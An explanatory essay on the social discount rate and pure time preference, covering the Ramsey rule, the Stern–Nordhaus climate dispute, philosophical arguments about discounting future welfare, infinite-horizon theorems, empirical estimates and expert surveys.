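# Pure time preference and the social discount rate in valuing the long-term future

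## How a social discount rate is built, and why Stern and Nordhaus disagreed

A social discount rate is the yearly rate at which a society reduces the value of future costs and benefits when it compares them with present ones. Governments need one whenever they do a cost-benefit analysis of a railway, a flood barrier or a climate policy, because the spending and the benefits fall in different years. The reduction compounds, so a benefit a century away keeps about 14% of its value at a rate of 2% a year and about 0.3% at 6%. The choice of rate can therefore determine the result for anything whose effects outlast a lifetime, even though it hardly matters for resurfacing a road.

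Part of the rate is usually there because people in the future will probably be richer, and an extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Another part, pure time preference, gives people's welfare less weight only because it comes later. Philosophers and economists have argued about pure time preference since the nineteenth century, and many of them hold that it should be zero. The argument reached a wider public in 2006 and 2007, when the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus disagreed sharply about how fast the world should cut its greenhouse gas emissions.

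### Discounting consumption and discounting welfare

In this literature, consumption means everything people use that adds to their lives. It includes goods with market prices, such as rice and housing, and things like clean air and safety, whose prices have to be estimated. Welfare, which economists also call utility, is how well those lives go. Discounting consumption means comparing the value of £100 of goods a century from now with that of £100 of goods today, while discounting welfare means comparing how much it matters to cure a headache then with how much it matters to cure an identical one now. Mintz-Woo (2021), in *A philosopher’s guide to discounting*, calls discounting in welfare "pure" and discounting in money "impure".

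The social discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which future consumption is discounted, while pure time preference, δ, is the yearly rate for future welfare. People often confuse the two. A government with a 3% social discount rate may still count the pain of its citizens' grandchildren in full, and discount their consumption because it expects them to be rich.

### The Ramsey rule

The usual bridge between r and δ is the Ramsey rule, after Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who published a theory of optimal saving in 1928. The derivation starts from a discounted sum of utilities:

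V = u(c₀) + u(c₁)/(1+δ) + u(c₂)/(1+δ)² + …

Here c is average consumption per person in each year and u(c) is the welfare it produces. Now suppose a planner gives up a small amount x of consumption today in order to gain an amount y in year t. The loss in welfare is x times u′(c₀), where u′ is marginal utility, the welfare from one more unit of consumption. The gain is y times u′(c) in year t, divided by (1+δ)^t because it comes later. The swap breaks even when the loss equals the gain, which is to say when

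x/y = [u′(c in year t) / u′(c₀)] ÷ (1+δ)^t

That ratio is the discount factor: the amount of consumption today that is worth one unit in year t.

Two assumptions turn it into a rate. The first concerns how fast marginal utility falls as people get richer. Economists generally assume that each 1% rise in consumption lowers it by η%, with η constant, so that u′(c) = c^(−η). The number η is the elasticity of marginal utility. The other assumption is that consumption per person grows at a steady rate g. Marginal utility then shrinks by a factor of (1+g)^η every year, and the discount factor becomes 1 ÷ [(1+δ)(1+g)^η]^t. By definition it is also 1 ÷ (1+r)^t. So 1+r = (1+δ)(1+g)^η, and for rates of a few per cent this comes very close to

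r = δ + ηg

The equality is exact in continuous time. The philosopher Hilary Greaves shows in *Discounting for climate change* that population size drops out, because an extra unit shared among more people gives each person proportionately less.

The product ηg is the wealth effect, and it can make r positive even with no pure time preference. If δ = 0, η = 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year, consumption doubles in about 35 years. With η = 1, someone who consumes twice as much gets half as much welfare from an extra pound. A pound in 35 years is therefore worth 50p today, and r is 2%, even though future welfare counts as much as present welfare. If people get poorer, the wealth effect is negative and can make r negative too. With δ = 0.5%, η = 1.5 and consumption shrinking by 1% a year, r is −1%, and the planner should value a future pound more than a present one.

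The rule holds only for small changes around an expected path, and a global climate policy would be a large change. It also treats everyone alive at a given date as equally well off, and all goods as a single good. Greaves points out that if material goods become abundant while the environment deteriorates, the right discount rate on environmental goods could be negative even while r is positive.

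### The climate dispute in numbers

Stern's report for the UK government came out in October 2006. It accepted the ethical case for a zero δ, then added 0.1% a year for the chance that humanity dies out from unrelated causes. With η = 1 and growth of 1.3%, this gave r = 1.4%. Nordhaus, an American economist who later won the Nobel prize, replied in 2007 with δ = 1.5%, η = 2 and growth of about 2%, or roughly 5.5% in all. (Greaves lists his 2008 book at δ = 1% and r = 5%, which would change little below.)

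Compounding does the rest. The middle rows of this table swap only the two men's values of δ.

| Parameters | δ | η | g | r | Value today of a $1 million harm in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Stern with Nordhaus's δ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | $63,000 |
| Nordhaus with Stern's δ | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | $18,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |

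The two rates differ by 4.1 percentage points. Pure time preference accounts for 1.4 of them, about a third, and the wealth effect for the other 2.7. Replacing Stern's δ with Nordhaus's changes the present value of the harm by a factor of about four, while replacing η and g changes it by a factor of about fourteen. The 2.7 points can't be split uniquely between η and g because the two are multiplied together. Raising η first attributes 1.3 points to η and 1.4 to growth, while raising growth first attributes 2.0 to η and 0.7 to growth.

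A good part of the gap between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates comes from different forecasts of how much richer future people will be. The popular account, in which Stern cared about future people and Nordhaus didn't, therefore gets the arithmetic mostly wrong. It fits Nordhaus's earlier work better. Dasgupta (2008), in *Discounting climate change*, compares Stern with a book Nordhaus published in 1994 and finds that the decisive difference is only in δ, the rate of pure time preference.

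Their policy advice differed accordingly. Stern called for strong action at once, at a cost Dasgupta puts at about 2% of rich countries' GDP every year. Nordhaus favoured what he called a climate-policy ramp, with modest controls now that tighten over the decades and more investment in ordinary capital and education in the meantime. Dasgupta argues that newer climate science had little to do with the difference. His good evidence for this is that the economist William Cline urged aggressive cuts in 1992, using older science but values of δ and η very close to Stern's.

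Nordhaus made a similar point with DICE, his Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy. He used it to find the path of saving and emission cuts that gives the highest discounted welfare. Sharp early cuts were optimal with Stern's near-zero δ and η of 1, but not with parameters that matched market interest rates and actual saving. Nordhaus concluded that the case for extreme immediate action depended on Stern's choice of δ together with his utility function.

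Estimates of climate damage still depend heavily on the discount rate. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, ran the latest DICE at several constant discount rates to find the social cost of carbon, the present value of the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. For emissions in 2020, the cost was $32 at 5%, $87 at 3%, $176 at 2% and $485 at 1%. In their standard run, the best policy lets warming reach 2.6 °C by 2100. At a 2% discount rate, limiting warming to 2 °C passes the cost-benefit test.

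### Market returns or ethical judgement

Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, attribute the gap between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates largely to a disagreement about how such rates should be chosen. Nordhaus took the descriptive approach. He treated r as the observable real return on capital, cited figures clustering around 6%, and chose δ and η to fit market evidence. Stern took the prescriptive approach, choosing δ and η on ethical grounds and accepting the r that followed.

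Opportunity cost is the best argument for the descriptive side. Suppose a sea wall yields 3% a year and other investments yield 6%. If the money for the wall comes from those investments, people in 2100 will be poorer than they could have been, however much we care about them. Greaves replies that this compares the wall with another investment, whereas the Ramsey rule compares it with consuming the money now. At a Ramsey rate of 1.4%, the wall is better than consumption, and the 6% investment is better still. This reply seems right, and it means the opportunity cost argument can rank projects but can't show that doing nothing is better than building the wall. The argument also assumes that somebody will make the 6% investment and pass the proceeds to the people the sea would have flooded. Finally, market returns include only what investors receive and leave out harm to everyone else, which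 is a problem when the subject is carbon emissions.

Nordhaus also argued on democratic grounds that interest rates reflect how much people are willing to save, and that a planner who overrides them puts personal ethics in place of the public's. He accused Stern of "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire". Greaves collects several replies. I think the strongest is that a person's impatience about their own retirement is no evidence of how they should treat someone not yet born.

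A more technical objection is that nobody observes δ, the rate of pure time preference, in a market. Descriptive economists observe a return r, assume values for η and g, and calculate δ as the remainder, δ = r − ηg. In an example from Greaves, if r is 4% and growth is 1.3%, then η = 1 implies a δ of 2.7%, while η = 3 implies 0.1%, so the same return and growth forecast can imply a very impatient society or an almost perfectly patient one. Any error in η or g carries over into δ, as does anything else that affects market returns, such as taxes, risk, borrowing limits or monopoly profits. The technical annexes to a discount-rate review that the UK government published in 2026 likewise argue that values of 1 to 1.5% from market calibrations are residuals of particular models and do not identify the ethical parameter. The calculation also assumes that the Ramsey rule describes real economies,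 and one economist who answered the survey by Nesje and colleagues wrote that the rule has no empirical support as such a description.

Nordhaus's later parameters illustrate the problem. In *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) presented a draft of the new DICE that cut δ from 1.5% to 1.0% and raised η from 1.45 to 1.5. They made these changes because market interest rates had fallen, not because they had found new reason to think future people matter more.

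The published 2024 version treats risk separately. Barrage and Nordhaus start with a riskless return of 2% and a premium of 5% for the risk of investing in the economy as a whole. They assume that climate investments carry half of that risk, so they add 2.5 points to get a near-term rate of 4.5%. The rate then declines, because uncertainty about growth lowers it more at distant dates. (The draft's δ and η fit this set-up only if growth is below 0.7% a year.) Without the risk premium, the part that corresponds to δ + ηg is about 2%, much closer to Stern's 1.4% than to Nordhaus's 5.5% in 2007. A fair amount of what was once attributed to impatience and the wealth effect seems to have been compensation for risk.

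The case for the prescriptive approach is that a social discount rate expresses how a society ought to weigh future goods, and interest-rate data alone cannot determine that. Dasgupta holds that such rates are "neither ethical primitives nor observables" but follow from a view about justice combined with a forecast.

The weak point of this approach is what it implies about saving. A planner who believes in δ = 0.1% and η = 1 should apply them to everything, which would mean wanting the present generation to save far more than people actually do, mostly for descendants who will be richer anyway. Some economists respond by raising δ. Others, including Dasgupta, keep δ near zero and raise η, which also reduces the saving required. Mintz-Woo argues that even if the parameters are moral judgements, philosophers' knowledge of moral theory does not help them much in choosing between, say, an η of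 1 and an η of 1.5.

### Why η is contested

Choosing a value for η is hard partly because the standard model uses it to represent how much a planner minds inequality between generations, inequality between people alive at the same time, and risk. There is no obvious reason why one number should describe all three, since a person can care a great deal about the gap between rich and poor but mind risk fairly little.

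The different roles of η can also have opposite effects on the case for cutting emissions. If future people are richer on average, a higher η raises r and weakens the case. But the costs of cutting emissions fall mainly on rich people today, and many of the beneficiaries will be poor people in hot countries, or people in futures where growth has failed. A higher η gives their losses more weight, which strengthens the case. Greaves concludes that in a full analysis, a higher η could either strengthen or weaken the case overall.

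This may help to explain an oddity in published estimates of the cost of carbon. In the regressions in *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon*, an extra point of δ lowers the estimated cost by $112 per ton of carbon, while an extra unit of η lowers it by only $45. One would expect η to have the larger effect since, as Mintz-Woo notes, a one-unit change in η moves r by more than a one-point change in δ once growth exceeds 1% a year.

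One way to understand η is to ask how much of a transfer from a rich person to someone with half as much money could be lost before the transfer stopped being worthwhile. The limit is half if η = 1, about 65% if η = 1.5, and 75% if η = 2. Many people who would accept η = 2 in a climate model might hesitate to support a redistributive tax that lost three-quarters of its revenue.

Economists can estimate η from a society's actual tax decisions. If a government sets income tax so that every taxpayer gives up the same amount of welfare, η equals ln(1 − marginal tax rate) divided by ln(1 − average tax rate). For someone who pays 21% of their income in tax and 30% on the last pound, η is about 1.5. The economists Ben Groom and David Maddison applied this method to the UK and got 1.515, and about 1.57 for the period from 1949 to 2010. The equal-sacrifice assumption is strong, since real tax schedules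 also reflect revenue needs, work incentives and political bargaining.

Other British evidence supports the same conclusion, though less directly. Estimates of η are about 1.32 from surveys of life satisfaction, about 1.6 from the response of consumption to interest rates, and 2.19 from purchases of insurance. Groom and Maddison's pooled estimate is 1.53. The insurance figure is the least relevant because it concerns private attitudes to risk, but leaving it out barely changes the pooled estimate. The UK review takes all this as strong evidence that the Treasury's current value of 1 is at the low end of the plausible range, but not as a reason to adopt exactly 1.5. It places the central value between 1 and 1.5. Using η = 1.5 in Stern's calculation, while keeping his δ and growth forecast, raises r to about 2.05% and cuts the present value of the million-dollar harm from $249,000 to about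 $131,000.

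## Arguments for and against a zero rate of pure time preference

Settling on a value of η still leaves δ open. The main argument for setting δ at zero is an appeal to impartiality, and it is short:

- Equal amounts of welfare have equal value unless some morally relevant difference separates them.
- The date at which someone lives is not a morally relevant difference.
- A positive δ gives equal amounts of welfare different weights when they differ only in date.

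One argument for setting δ to zero is that a positive δ discriminates by date alone, and dates don't matter. The first premise is true by definition, because δ is what remains of the discount rate after allowing for wealth and probability. The second is controversial. The philosopher Simon Caney defends it on the grounds that a person's place in time makes them no more deserving and their needs no less pressing. Nordhaus presented this kind of impartiality as a peculiarity of British utilitarianism, but Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, notes that Caney rejects utilitarianism and that John Rawls, perhaps its best-known modern critic, also rejected pure time preference.

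Greaves sets out another argument, from the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose Sarah could live in this century or the next (freezing an embryo would make this possible). Her life would go 10% better in the next century, and nobody else would be affected. By the Pareto principle, an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one, so Sarah should live later. But a planner with a δ of 1% values the later life, a hundred years on, at 41% of the earlier one, and so prefers the outcome that is worse for Sarah.

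Anyone with a positive δ must also decide how to weigh past events. If the same 1% applies backwards, a death two centuries ago was seven times as bad as a death today, which is absurd. If it applies only forwards, people's judgements change as time passes even if they learn nothing new. In an example from Greaves, Ben discounts future pleasures by 60% per day but never discounts past ones. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday. By Wednesday he regrets this, as he could have predicted on Monday. Greaves treats this as a fairly mild inconsistency, since Ben never tries to undo his own plan.

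### What Ramsey, Pigou and Harrod argued

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. Economists have quoted the remark ever since, but the paper uses it to introduce the assumption of no discounting and does not go on to argue for it. Ramsey's main contribution was to work out how much a nation should save if it values later enjoyments as much as earlier ones.

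Ramsey supposed that welfare has an upper limit, which he called Bliss, and that a nation should minimise its total shortfall from Bliss over all time. On the best path, the amount saved each year times the marginal utility of consumption equals Bliss minus current welfare. In his illustration, Bliss is 8 units of welfare, and a family spending £200 a year has 3. Spending another pound would add about a sixtieth of a unit. If the family's income is £500, it should save the other £300, because 300/60 equals 8 − 3. Ramsey admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

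Ramsey also examined positive discounting and argued that the rate would have to be constant. His example was a rate at which welfare loses half its weight every century, or about 0.7% a year. If people discounted the next fifty years more steeply than later ones, those alive in 1928 and those alive in 2000 would disagree about how to weigh 2000 against 2050.

Robinson (1990), in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, explains that in 1920 the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou distinguished what people want from what satisfies them. Pigou thought the two usually matched closely enough for market prices to guide policy, with time preference as the great exception. He thought people want a present pleasure more than an equal future one purely through faulty reasoning, and so save too little and waste natural resources. This criticism applies to how individuals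 manage their own lives, not to how a government should weigh one person's welfare against another's, since someone could plan their own old age perfectly and still care nothing for people born after their death. Pigou dealt with that problem separately, as "our preference for ourselves over our descendants", and held that the state is a trustee for the unborn, but he reported wide agreement only that it should protect their interests "in some degree".

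In 1948, Roy Harrod called pure time preference a polite name for rapacity and said that government planners should ignore it. But according to Robinson, he also found it useful. Harrod was a follower of Keynes who feared a post-war slump, and impatient consumers support demand by spending more and saving less. These views are consistent because impatience could help employment in 1948 without justifying giving less weight to people living in 2048.

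### Cowen and Parfit against the usual reasons

In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit went through the usual reasons for discounting the future one by one. They argued that each, where it is sound at all, supports a discount for something other than time:

- **Probability.** Distant predictions are often less reliable. But then we should discount for unreliability, which does not grow at a fixed rate every year. In *The Further Future*, an earlier essay, Parfit imagined radiation escaping in 400 years' time. People may have found a remedy by then, which makes the predicted deaths less likely. It does not make any death that does occur less bad.
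- **Opportunity cost.** Money invested now can grow, but many benefits cannot be reinvested. If an airport destroys a beautiful valley, the people who would have enjoyed it in 2100 lose as much as those who would have enjoyed it next year.
- **Richer successors.** The wealth effect already allows for this, and it is no reason to discount the pain of someone who happens to be poor in 2100.
- **Democracy.** Voters may care less about the future, and a government may have to respect their wishes. Whether voters are right to care less is a separate question.

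Parfit wrote that at a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. His figure is slightly off, because 1.05^400 is about 300 million, and one present death outweighs a billion future deaths only after about 425 years. At lower rates this takes longer, about 2,080 years at 1% and about 20,700 at 0.1%. The example is an argument against discounting welfare or lives at 5%. A government can discount consumption at 5% because it expects rapid growth without accepting Parfit's result, provided that it doesn't apply the same rate to deaths.

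Some economists would accept a zero rate of pure time preference between generations but keep a positive one within each person's life. Cowen argues in *What is the correct intergenerational discount rate?* that the two rates must be equal to avoid strongly counterintuitive results, and that both can plausibly be zero.

### Stubborn Attachments

Cowen (2007) stressed how gaps in welfare widen over time. His book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) builds a political philosophy on near-zero discounting and makes sustained economic growth the main aim of policy. He measures growth by "Wealth Plus", which adds leisure, unpaid work at home and the environment to ordinary income. Because growth compounds, a society that grows by 2% a year is about seven times as rich after two centuries as one that grows by 1%. If future people count fully, that gap matters more than most of what governments argue about.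 Cowen also treats human rights as nearly absolute limits on the pursuit of growth.

Cowen's conclusion about the importance of growth needs a fairly low η as well as a low δ. With η = 1, the faster-growing society has gained about twice as much welfare per person by year 200 as the slower one, but with η = 2 it has gained only 14% more, because both societies are by then so rich that extra consumption adds little welfare.

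Growth also can't compound forever on a finite planet. If incomes eventually level off, faster growth would get people to that level sooner without raising it, and ensuring that civilisation survives could matter more. Cowen partly anticipates this objection by insisting that growth be sustainable. Critics also object that he supports redistribution to today's poor mainly where it helps growth, and that he treats rights as a separate commitment without clearly explaining when they can be overridden.

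### Partiality towards one's own generation

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1999 that people may justifiably favour their own generation, much as they may favour their families. In his scheme, each generation gives itself extra weight and treats all later ones equally. Mogensen develops a version he calls discounting for kinship. The next generation are our children, or our nephews and nieces, and the one after that are our grandchildren. Common sense allows us less partiality towards each successive generation.

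Mogensen thinks Caney overlooks the possibility that someone can care more about people nearer in time without thinking that dates affect anyone's worth. Similarly, a man who cares more about his wife than about a stranger doesn't think that strangers have lower moral status.

Greaves reports the standard reply, made by several philosophers, that calling future welfare equally valuable does not oblige anyone to maximise total value. We could keep an impartial ranking of outcomes and add a permission to favour our own. Mogensen, following the philosopher J. Paul Kelleher, answers that economists need not read their welfare function as an impartial ranking. It can represent what a particular society has most reason to do. Dasgupta objects that partiality belongs in private life and public officials should not indulge it. That objection seems hasty, since almost every government favours its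 own citizens.

Parfit allowed that kinship might justify some discounting, but not of grave harms, and not at a constant rate. Mogensen replies that special ties do affect the ethics of harm, since most people would think it worse to divert a runaway trolley towards their own child than towards a stranger. He concedes that most future people will not be any given person's relatives. But for a global decision such as climate policy, he suggests treating present humanity as a single group that is related to the whole next generation roughly as parents are to their children.

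Even if this argument from partiality is right, it doesn't support the usual constant rate of discounting. Suppose everyone is owed one unit of concern whenever they live, and the present generation is owed nine more, a bonus that halves for every 35 years into the future. A person alive today then counts for almost ten times as much as someone in the distant future, but never more than ten times. With a constant δ of 2%, the ratio passes ten after 116 years and reaches a billion after about 1,050. Partiality can therefore justify a positive δ for the next few generations, but not a constant rate that lets one death today outweigh a billion deaths in the distant future.

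### How much the present should save

Ramsey's calculation that £300 of a £500 income should be saved became a standard objection to a zero δ. Arrow calculated that, under plausible-looking assumptions, impartiality between generations would require people to save more than two-thirds of their income.

The simplest version of the problem comes from Dasgupta. Output is a fixed fraction R of wealth, and wealth includes skills, knowledge, health and natural resources as well as machines. On the best path the Ramsey rule holds with r = R, so consumption grows at (R − δ)/η. Wealth has to grow at the same rate, and the share of output that society must save to achieve this is

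s = (R − δ)/(ηR)

With a return on investment of R = 4%, a rate of pure time preference of δ = 0.1% and an elasticity of marginal utility of η = 1, the optimal saving rate is 97.5%. It falls to about 49% with η = 2, 32% with η = 3 and 24% with η = 4. Raising δ to 3% while keeping η at 1 would also lower it, to 25%. Dasgupta raises η instead because the objection is that poorer people would be sacrificing for richer ones, and a higher δ would reduce the sacrifice even if future people were going to be poorer.

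The 97.5% saving rate also depends heavily on the model, in which returns on wealth never diminish and nothing improves without investment. Stern objected that this model was artificial. In the standard textbook growth model, returns on capital diminish and technology improves by itself. Ignoring depreciation and population growth, the best long-run saving rate is then αg/(δ + ηg), where α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital. If α is a third and δ = 0, the best rate is a third of income when η = 1 and 22% when η = 1.5, which is high in both cases but no longer absurd. Dasgupta replies that his model already counts education and research as saving, so there is no technical progress left to add that happens without investment.

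Greaves points out that the objection has more force than the similar complaint that utilitarianism asks too much of the rich, because here the beneficiaries will be richer than the people making the sacrifice. But δ is a poor tool for limiting sacrifice. Rawls said that such adjustments "simply mitigate the consequences of mistaken principles". Parfit thought that if no generation has to sacrifice more than a certain amount, we should say so rather than pretend that future benefits matter less. Kelleher similarly replies that a planner can rank outcomes without pure time preference and then ask separately whether the best one demands an unfair sacrifice from people alive now. A separate limit on sacrifice also has a practical advantage over a high δ, which discounts a future catastrophe even when preventing it would cost almost nothing.

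### Infinite futures

The technical objection to a zero rate is that welfare summed over an endless future is usually infinite. Heal explains in *Discounting* that this happens whenever welfare stays above some positive level, so the sum cannot be used to rank a better future above a good one. If welfare has an upper limit, any positive δ makes the sum finite.

Changing the formula doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose generations alternate between good and bad lives, giving the stream (1, 0, 1, 0, …). We can rearrange these lives by keeping the first in place, moving the good lives at dates 3, 5, 7, … to dates 2, 3, 5, …, and moving each bad life two dates later. The new stream, (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …), contains the same lives but is better at date 2 and worse at no date. If every rearrangement leaves a stream equally good, the two streams are equally good, yet the Pareto principle makes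 the second one better.

This contradiction requires moving infinitely many lives. Peter Diamond's result of 1965 needs only finite rearrangements, which cannot produce it by themselves. He considered streams in which each generation's welfare lies between 0 and 1, and proved that no complete and transitive ranking of them meets three conditions:

- Rearranging finitely many generations leaves a stream equally good.
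- A stream that is better at some date and worse at none is better overall.
- The ranking is continuous, so that it never jumps when welfare changes by a tiny amount at every date. (The distance between two streams is the largest gap between them at any date.)

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed in 2003 that no real-valued function of infinite welfare streams satisfies both the Pareto principle and indifference to finite rearrangements, as long as welfare can take at least two values. Their proof does not assume that the function is continuous.

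The proof can be sketched using streams of zeros and ones. Number the fractions between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂ and so on. For each real number z between 0 and 1, let A(z) be the stream with a 1 at date n whenever qₙ is less than z, and a 0 otherwise. Let B(z) be the same stream with its first 0 changed to a 1, so that B(z) must score higher than A(z). For any larger number z′, A(z′) has infinitely many 1s that A(z) lacks. After swapping the values at no more than two dates in B(z), which leaves its score unchanged, B(z) is worse than A(z′) at some dates and better at none, so it must score lower. The gaps between the scores of A(z) and B(z) for different values of z therefore never overlap. Each gap contains a fraction that no other gap contains, but there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such scores can exist.

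Diamond's theorem follows from this one because, with continuity, every stream would be exactly as good as some constant stream, whose level could serve as the score.

Tjalling Koopmans took a different route in 1960. He did not require equal treatment of generations at all. He assumed a numerical utility function over endless consumption programmes that met these conditions:

- It is continuous, in the same sense as Diamond's ranking.
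- First-period consumption makes a difference in at least some cases.
- The ranking of first-period options does not depend on what comes later, nor the ranking of later programmes on what comes first.
- If two programmes start identically, dropping the first period and moving everything else forward leaves their ranking unchanged.
- There is a best programme and a worst one.

Koopmans proved that such a function must show impatience over at least part of its range, meaning that it is preferable for the better of the first two periods to come first. If trade-offs between the first two periods also don't depend on anything later, the function can be written as a discounted sum of utilities, with a yearly discount factor strictly between 0 and 1.

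One reply is to give up continuity. Greaves notes that Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete, time-impartial ranking can then satisfy the remaining conditions. Later work by William Zame and Luc Lauwers showed that nobody can write such a ranking down explicitly, so it is of little use to a planner.

The overtaking criterion is more practical. It ranks one stream above another if the first stream's running total of welfare eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. It treats generations equally but leaves some pairs unranked. For example, the running totals of (2, 0, 2, 0, …) are 2, 2, 4, 4, …, while those of (1, 2, 0, 2, 0, …) are 1, 3, 3, 5, …, so neither stays ahead. This incompleteness seems tolerable, since a government rarely has to choose between streams like these.

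The future may also be finite. A yearly chance of extinction can keep expected total welfare finite without giving less weight to anyone who does exist. Heal warns that a finite horizon changes less than one might hope, because the best plan for a very long future resembles the best plan for an endless one. But a finite horizon removes the impossibility, because adding up welfare across a finite number of generations treats them equally and respects the Pareto principle. Dasgupta adds that Koopmans's conditions are compatible with an extremely small δ, and Greaves suggests 10⁻¹⁰⁰% a year, so these theorems give no reason to choose 1% or 2%.

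### Planners who doubt their own ethics

In *Nondogmatic Social Discounting* (2020), Antony Millner asked what planners should do if they disagree about δ but each admits that they might change their mind. Such a planner values next year partly according to the views they may hold by then. Millner proved that planners who are open to one another's views in this way all arrive at the same discount rate for the distant future.

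A case with two planners shows why the shared rate tends to be low. One has a δ of 0.1% and the other 3%, and each has a 1% chance every year of adopting the other's view. The impatient planner discounts the first year at 3%, but the rate they apply to later years falls below 1% within a century. Both planners' rates approach 0.8%, which is well below the 1.55% average of their starting values. The lower rate has more influence because welfare in the distant future keeps most of its value in scenarios where the planner has become patient, and almost none in the others.

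If the yearly chance of switching is only 0.1%, the shared rate is 0.2%, though it takes much longer to emerge. More doubt therefore raises the shared rate in this example, and a planner who began at 0.1% has to discount somewhat more. A planner who is certain that δ should be 3% has no reason to change it.

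## How the rate is estimated and what governments use

The ethical arguments leave room for a small positive δ, at least for the next few generations, so many economists look for evidence of how people weigh the future. An obvious source is individuals' choices about their own money, which show that people are very impatient, but not consistently so.

Someone offered £100 today or £105 in a month may well take the £100, but the same person offered £100 in twelve months or £105 in thirteen may well decide to wait. With a constant discount rate the two answers would match, since each choice trades a month's delay for £5. Psychologists and economists call the observed pattern hyperbolic discounting because a hyperbola describes it well, with a reward t months away given a weight of 1/(1+kt). With k = 0.06, £105 in a month is worth about £99 now, so the person takes the £100. A year ahead, the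 £100 is worth about £58.10 and the £105 about £59.00, so the person plans to wait, but changes their mind when the year is up.

*Individual discount rates* (Matousek, Havranek and Irsova, 2022) pooled more than 900 estimates from 56 experimental studies. After correcting for researchers' tendency not to publish odd-looking results, it estimated an average discount rate of 33% a year. At that rate, a million pounds a century from now is worth less than a thousandth of a penny today.

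Nobody proposes that governments use the discount rates found in these experiments, and the experiments don't measure δ anyway. Subjects choose between sums of money, so their answers also depend on whether they are short of cash, can borrow cheaply, expect to be richer later or trust the experimenter to pay.

In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study for the UK Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) exclude private impatience from δ. (The Green Book is the Treasury's manual for appraising public spending.) Their δ is part of a formula for the welfare of a whole society, so the relevant evidence concerns social preferences. They also exclude individual mortality risk. A worker may reasonably discount a pension because they might die before collecting it, but the state will still have to pay other pensioners.

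Surveys about public benefits come closer to the right question. In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) asked Americans to choose between programmes that would save lives now and programmes that would save more lives later. For the median respondent, saving one person today was as good as saving six people in 25 years or 45 people in 100 years. These answers imply yearly rates of about 7.4% and 3.9%, so the public also seems to discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. But many people who favoured the present programme explained that future technology would provide other ways to save lives, which is a judgement about probability that δ is supposed to leave out.

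The estimated rate also depends heavily on how the question is worded. In *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference* (2003), Shane Frederick asked people directly how a death from pollution next year compares with one in a hundred years, and most called them equally bad. If one form of question produces a rate near 4% and another produces zero, neither is a secure basis for policy. Freeman and Groom say that high-quality estimates of social preferences are scarce, and they rely partly on expert opinion instead.

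### What the experts recommend

The main source of expert opinion is *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), by Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje. It surveyed more than 200 experts, mostly economists who had published on social discounting, about discounting for a global public project with effects over a century or more. Earlier surveys had asked for a single rate, but this one also asked separately for δ, η, growth and the risk-free interest rate, and for the lowest and highest social discount rates each expert would accept.

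The experts' answers on δ had a mean of 1.1%, a median of 0.5% and a mode of zero. A few very high answers pulled up the mean. The median recommended social discount rate was 2%, which over three-quarters of the experts found acceptable. About nine in ten would accept some rate between 1% and 3%.

Experts can agree on 2% without agreeing on the Ramsey rule. Putting their average δ, η and growth forecast into the rule gives about 3.4%, while their average recommendation was about 2.3%. Most of them evidently adjusted for something else, such as uncertainty or market interest rates. Two experts who set δ at zero and 1% can therefore both recommend 2%, so their agreement helps a finance ministry choose a rate but doesn't settle what δ should be.

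Nesje and colleagues later put similar questions to a smaller group of philosophers and published the comparison with economists in 2023 as *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*. The two professions' typical social discount rates were close enough to support similar climate policies, although their reasons for those rates differed.

For the 2026 UK review, Freeman and Groom surveyed a wide range of stakeholders. Respondents mostly wanted the Treasury to keep basing its rate on social welfare rather than on private investors' returns. They thought the Treasury's η of 1 was too low, strongly favoured lower rates for more distant dates, and suggested adding about 1% for risk. Many expected growth in consumption per person to slow from 1.5% to 1% over the next century.

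Freeman and Groom helped run all three surveys and wrote the review that drew on them. The evidence for 2% is therefore less independent than one might assume from the number of surveys, though this overlap is no reason to distrust the answers.

### Why disagreement can lower the long-run rate

In *Gamma Discounting* (2001), the economist Martin Weitzman surveyed about 2,160 economists on what real discount rate to use for projects to counter climate change. Their answers had a mean of about 4% and a standard deviation of about 3%. Weitzman treated each answer as a rate that might be correct, and averaged the corresponding discount factors rather than the rates, because the factors determine a project's present value.

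Suppose the discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. With continuous compounding, £1 in a hundred years is worth 37p today at 1% and less than a tenth of a penny at 7%. The average is 18p, equivalent to a single rate of 1.7%. Over one year, the same averaging gives a rate of almost exactly 4%. The 7% rate matters for near dates, but over a century it reduces the £1 to so little that it adds almost nothing to the average.

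Weitzman's survey answers roughly followed a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve that starts at zero. If the mean is m and the standard deviation is s, the average discount factor after t years is

1 ÷ (1 + ts²/m)^(m²/s²)

With a mean m = 4% and a standard deviation s = 3%, the discount factor at 100 years is 0.123, compared with 0.018 at a constant 4%, so a benefit a century away is worth nearly seven times as much. The forward rate, which discounts from one year to the next, starts at 4% and falls to about 1.2% by year 100. If m and s are equal, the formula becomes 1/(1+mt), the same hyperbola that describes how impatient individuals discount.

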